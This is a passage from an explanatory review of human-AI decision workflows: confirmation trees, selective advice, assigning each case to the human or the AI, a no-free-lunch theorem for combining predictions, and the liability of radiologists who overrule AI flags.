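| Second opinion on request (Lu and colleagues) | No significant change among those who asked | 14 points higher among those who asked | Most people never asked | Weak: 31 matched pairs |

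## Workflows that keep the two judgements separate

In every design in the previous section, one person still saw the AI's advice and had to decide whether to believe it. Other workflows avoid that step by having a second person settle disagreements, having software withhold advice that is unlikely to help, or assigning each case entirely to the human or the AI. When the AI is weaker than the human, some of these workflows can do much better than ordinary advice, but the gain depends largely on whether the two make the same mistakes.

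### A second person settles disagreements

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A human and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second human judges the case and makes the decision.

When there are only two possible answers, the tree is right if the first human and the AI are both right, or if just one of them is right and the second human agrees with that one. Let pH be the accuracy of each human and pA the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, then

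accuracy of the tree = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

Subtracting pH, the accuracy of one human alone, and simplifying leaves

gain over one human = pH × (1 − pH) × (2pA − 1)

The gain is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, no matter how much less accurate it is than the humans. In the invented example, where the human is right 85% of the time and the AI 70%, the tree raises accuracy by 5.1 points, to 90.1%. Ordinary advice, accepted at typical rates, lowered accuracy to 83.5%.

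The tree does better simply because the second human is good at the task. The second human sides with the AI 85% of the time when the AI is right and the first human is wrong, but only 15% of the time when the reverse is true. People who receive advice rarely choose this well. To match the tree, a person who accepted 10% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer would have to accept 73% of the right advice that contradicted it.

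However, another equally good human would be more useful than the AI. With pH in place of pA, the formula gives a gain of 8.9 points, and a majority vote of three humans is right in 93.9% of cases. But the majority vote takes more work. It always needs two humans and sometimes a third, an average of 2.26 human judgements per case. The tree needs a second human only in the 36% of cases where the first human and the AI disagree, an average of 1.36. An organisation that can't put two people on every case might still choose the tree.

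### How the tree did on real decisions

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second human in 20% to 49% of cases, although the paper's main text gives the lower figure as 22%.

The researchers simulated the tree by taking answers that people had given without AI and combining them in every possible pair. A real tie-breaker might guess that a case is contested and judge it differently. The comparison also favours the tree, because it uses up to 50% more human work than advice does. A fairer test would give advised humans a second opinion as often as the tree does.

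The tree also performed badly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it was 11.9 points less accurate than advised humans and 17.2 points less accurate than humans working alone. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised humans, and it was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate than advised humans as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

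Second humans were less selective than the formula assumes. They sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. People in these datasets were right about 69% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have sided with a wrong AI in about 31% of disagreements. Cases that mislead the AI apparently often mislead people too. The ratio of 71% to 53% is 1.3, lower than the 1.7 for people who received advice. The tree's advantage came mostly from accepting more of the AI's answers, which helps when the AI is stronger than the human but could do harm when it is weaker.

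The book reviews are the most relevant dataset because the AI was four points less accurate than people on them. The tree still did better than advice by 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4). It needed a second human in 22% of cases, close to the 24% we would expect if errors were independent. But this is a much milder test than one with an AI 15 points weaker than the people using it.

The choice of tie-breaker also matters. The best third of performers gained 5.6 points over advice when another top performer settled their disagreements, but lost 2.9 points when someone from the bottom third did. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role, since they would then see only the contested cases.

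### How shared errors shrink the gains

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when errors overlap. It measures the overlap with *Cohen's κ* (kappa), which is 0 when two parties agree no more often than expected from their accuracies alone and 1 when they always agree. In the paper's model, the second human repeats the first human's answer in some cases and judges independently in the rest. If the two are equally accurate, the share of repeated answers equals κ.

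If the AI's errors remain independent of the humans', their equations simplify to

gain from adding the AI = (1 − κ) × pH × (1 − pH) × (2pA − 1)

gain from adding two humans = (1 − κ)² × pH × (1 − pH) × (2pH − 1)

Here κ is the overlap between humans. It reduces the gain from the majority vote more than the gain from the tree, because both of the added humans share the first one's errors, while in the tree only the tie-breaker does. The table applies the model to the invented example, and its middle column adds a modest overlap between the AI and the first human.

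| Overlap between humans | Tree, AI errors independent | Tree, AI overlaps with first human (κ = 0.2) | Three humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 87.6% | 93.9% |
| κ = 0.5 | 87.6% | 86.3% | 87.2% |

When the overlap between humans exceeds about 0.43, an AI that is right 70% of the time is a better addition than a human who is right 85% of the time, if the AI makes different mistakes. But if the overlap between the AI and the first human exceeds about 0.4, adding the AI lowers accuracy. At that point, the AI does no better than a coin flip when it isn't repeating the first human's answer.

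In five of the six datasets in this paper, humans overlapped more with each other than with the AI. The tree beat a majority vote of three humans in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone beat the tree in every dataset, so these results don't show how the tree performs with a weak AI.

An organisation can also tune the tree toward the kind of error it would rather make, which it can't do with a majority vote of humans. If the AI labels almost everything as cancer, either human can trigger a recall, so the tree catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. If the AI labels almost nothing as cancer, both humans have to agree to recall a woman.

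### Advice only when it should help

A cheaper alternative to a tie-breaker is to keep one human and show the AI's advice only when it is likely to improve that person's decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which selective advice improved decisions significantly more than advice on every case.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, developed a version that adapts to each user. The person answers first, and the system then estimates how likely its own answer is to be right and how likely the person is to accept it. It also counts the time people spend on resolving a disagreement as a cost. If there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule amounts to showing opposing advice when

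chance of acceptance × (2 × chance that the advice is right − 1) > cost of a disagreement

Suppose an organisation would tolerate ten disagreements to prevent one wrong decision. Each disagreement then counts as 0.1 of a wrong decision, so the system shows advice only when its expected value is above 0.1. Advice that is 80% likely to be right and that the person accepts half the time is worth 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, so the system shows it. At the same acceptance rate, advice that is 55% likely to be right is worth 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.05, so the system withholds it.

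Even if showing disagreements had no downside, the advice would have to be more likely right than wrong to be worth showing. In the invented example, the AI is right in only 29% of its disagreements with the human. A selective system would therefore withhold most opposing advice, and it could help only by identifying the minority of disagreements in which the AI is probably right.

That takes a lot of data about each user. The system needs the person's past decisions without advice, their confidence in each one, the correct answers, and a record of which advice they accepted. Wolczynski and colleagues propose collecting all this during a trial period on cases where mistakes do no harm. The system would also need retraining if the person's habits changed.

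The method was tested on simulated people making decisions about heart disease, loans and staff departures. In one heart-disease setting, the human was right 83% of the time and the AI 78%. An AI that always gave its advice made decisions worse on average, even when disagreements carried no penalty. The selective system either improved decisions or avoided making them worse.

Another simulation modelled a doctor who diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women, and who was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. The selective system corrected more of this doctor's mistakes than ordinary advice did, while disagreeing with the doctor less often, because it concentrated on advice that was both accurate and confident enough to persuade the doctor. These results show what is possible if people respond to advice roughly as the simulation assumes, but a simulation can't show whether real doctors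 do.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) derives a similar rule for a system that can provide only a limited amount of information, which is that the system should show information when the expected reduction in the person's errors exceeds a threshold. Results from tests with real people are less clear. In two user studies, people could do better when the system chose what to show than when they chose themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. The paper suggests that people may be less inclined to follow information that appears automatically than information they requested. This fits the earlier experiment in which people who requested a second opinion seemed to use it fairly well.

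When advice is selective, users may also draw conclusions from whether it appears at all. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants read in the instructions that the AI would give a recommendation only when it was highly valuable, and that they would otherwise see "No advice available." That description gives users a reason to accept any advice that appears, which is dangerous if the system overestimates its own accuracy. Users may also take missing advice as a sign that their answer is right, much as mammogram readers seem to have done with missing marks.

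### Giving each case to the human or the AI

An organisation can divide cases between a human and an AI instead of combining their judgements on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to do this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and tested it on fact-checking. In their 2024 experiment, online participants used probabilities from GPT-4o, then a leading model, to help them judge whether statements were true.

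The method starts by measuring how often people are right when they see each level of AI probability. If an AI with accurate probabilities gives a statement a 95% probability of being true, following it gives the right answer 95% of the time. If people who see that 95% are right only 90% of the time, the AI should decide such cases alone. If the AI's probability is 55% and people who see it are right 70% of the time, the people should decide.

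The researchers used one round of judgements to predict the best arrangement, then tested it and four others in a new experiment. Each participant judged eight statements under each arrangement. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the remaining cases, along with the AI's probabilities. But people did about equally well on those cases without the probabilities, because the probabilities added little to what people already knew when the AI was unsure. When people had to make every decision, showing them the probabilities improved accuracy. A signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact number.

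If people used the AI's probabilities perfectly, automating cases would not improve accuracy. Participants did worse on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, whereas the earlier chest X-ray experiment suggested that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

An AI that is less accurate than a human on average can still be more accurate on some cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human is right 85% of the time and the AI 70%, but the AI is confident on 30% of cases and gets 95% of those right. If the human is right on 90% of those cases, giving them to the AI raises total accuracy to 86.5% and cuts the human's caseload by 30%. If the human is right on 97% of them, giving them to the AI lowers total accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Before assigning cases by the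 AI's confidence, the organisation therefore has to know how accurate people are on the same cases.

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose three models:

- **AI first.** The AI gathers the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
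- **Doctor first.** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. For example, the AI might clear normal scans and pass on the abnormal ones.

In the first two models, the AI can help without suggesting a diagnosis, which makes them attractive when the radiologist is better at diagnosis than the AI. But a summary that leaves out an important detail could mislead the radiologist as badly as a wrong diagnosis.

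Case allocation carries a greater risk, since no human sees the scans that the AI clears. A weak AI that confidently misses one kind of tumour would miss it every time, and nobody would notice until patients became ill. The AI's probabilities must also be accurate. Developers can correct them using past cases, but a new scanner or a different group of patients may make them wrong again. In some fields the law requires a human decision, which rules out this model. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt any of the models.

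The best division also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still judge a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, though this would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

All these workflows work better in some situations than others. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove that this is unavoidable for a large class of rules. In their setup, two or more parties each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Every party is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, and its score is the share of correct answers.

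Under these conditions, any rule that doesn't always follow the same party will in some situations be less accurate than the worst party alone. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following whoever is most confident. The only exception is that a rule may switch to another party when that party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

An invented set of 18 cases, adapted from their proof, shows how averaging can fail.

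| Number of cases | Correct answer | Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% |

The human and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the human gives a probability of one third in three cases, and the answer is yes in one of them. Each party alone makes three mistakes. Averaging their probabilities gives "yes" every time and makes four mistakes. Following whoever is more confident also makes four. Following the human except when the AI is certain makes only two.

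Someone with records of both parties' past answers could do better still. They would notice that the correct answer is always no when one party gives 33% and the other 75%, and a rule based on that pattern would get all 18 cases right. People can use calibration to judge how much to trust each party on its own, but not to work out what a particular combination of answers means.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid the theorem's result. One is for the parties' errors to be independent, which is why the tree works so well in the simple formula. The other is to learn how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. An organisation can do this by recording the human's unaided decision, the AI's prediction and the correct answer for the same cases. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests designing for independence by training AI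 on information that people aren't already using.

The theorem shows that a rule can fail, not that it usually does, and it doesn't cover questions with more than two possible answers. It also assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong. If probabilities are scored by squared error instead, their average never does worse than the less accurate party, which agrees with the earlier finding that averaging estimates is safer than choosing between them.

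### Showing no AI advice

Peng and colleagues' theorem allows only a few rules, and one of them is to always follow the same party. Under that rule, a human who is more accurate than the AI decides without it and is guaranteed their unaided score.

Withholding the AI's advice means losing the chance to correct some of the human's mistakes. In the invented example, the human is wrong in 15% of cases, and the AI is right in more than two thirds of those. Withholding the advice makes most sense when the AI rarely corrects the human, or when nobody knows how often it does.

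An organisation can withhold the AI's advice temporarily and run the AI in the background while people work, as in the trial of simulated consultations described at the start. This produces the joint record of human and AI answers that the other workflows need, without influencing anyone's decisions. After a few hundred cases with known outcomes, the organisation could estimate how often the AI would have corrected the human's answer and how often it would have contradicted a correct one.

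### The legal risk of overruling an AI

A doctor who knows the AI is less accurate may still follow it for fear of a lawsuit. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how mock jurors judge radiologists accused of missing a disease. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two of the cases: a brain bleed that caused permanent damage and a lung cancer that killed the patient.

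When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had missed it, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the problem too. Bettelheim's article doesn't give the figures for that comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear. Mock jurors may decide differently from real ones, and there are few court rulings on the question.

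In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the jurors weren't punishing anyone for correctly overruling an AI. But radiologists can't know in advance which of their disagreements with the AI will turn out badly. They get no credit for correctly ignoring a false alarm, but the AI's flag becomes evidence against them if they miss a real abnormality by ignoring it.

This gives even a more accurate radiologist a reason to follow flags they don't believe. Suppose a radiologist orders another scan whenever the chance of disease exceeds 2%, the point at which the expected loss from missing the disease equals the cost of the scan. If having ignored a flag makes a missed disease 50% worse for the radiologist, the threshold falls to about 1.3%. The radiologist would then order extra scans after wrong flags as well as right ones, and a weak AI produces many wrong flags. Bernstein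 also warns of such defensive medicine, which raises costs and worries patients.

Liability discourages radiologists from dismissing what the AI flags, but they face little legal risk in ordering a scan for something suspicious it has not flagged. The likely result is more false alarms rather than more missed disease. This is consistent with the aneurysm study, in which two radiologists said they felt compelled to order follow-up.

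Some remedies don't require a better AI. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong, so a hospital that measures its system's error rate may also protect its staff. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce the legal risk. A second radiologist who settles disagreements, as in the confirmation tree, might therefore make it easier to overrule a wrong flag, though nobody has tested that workflow with a jury. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, but such laws might not help a doctor who overruled an AI that was right.
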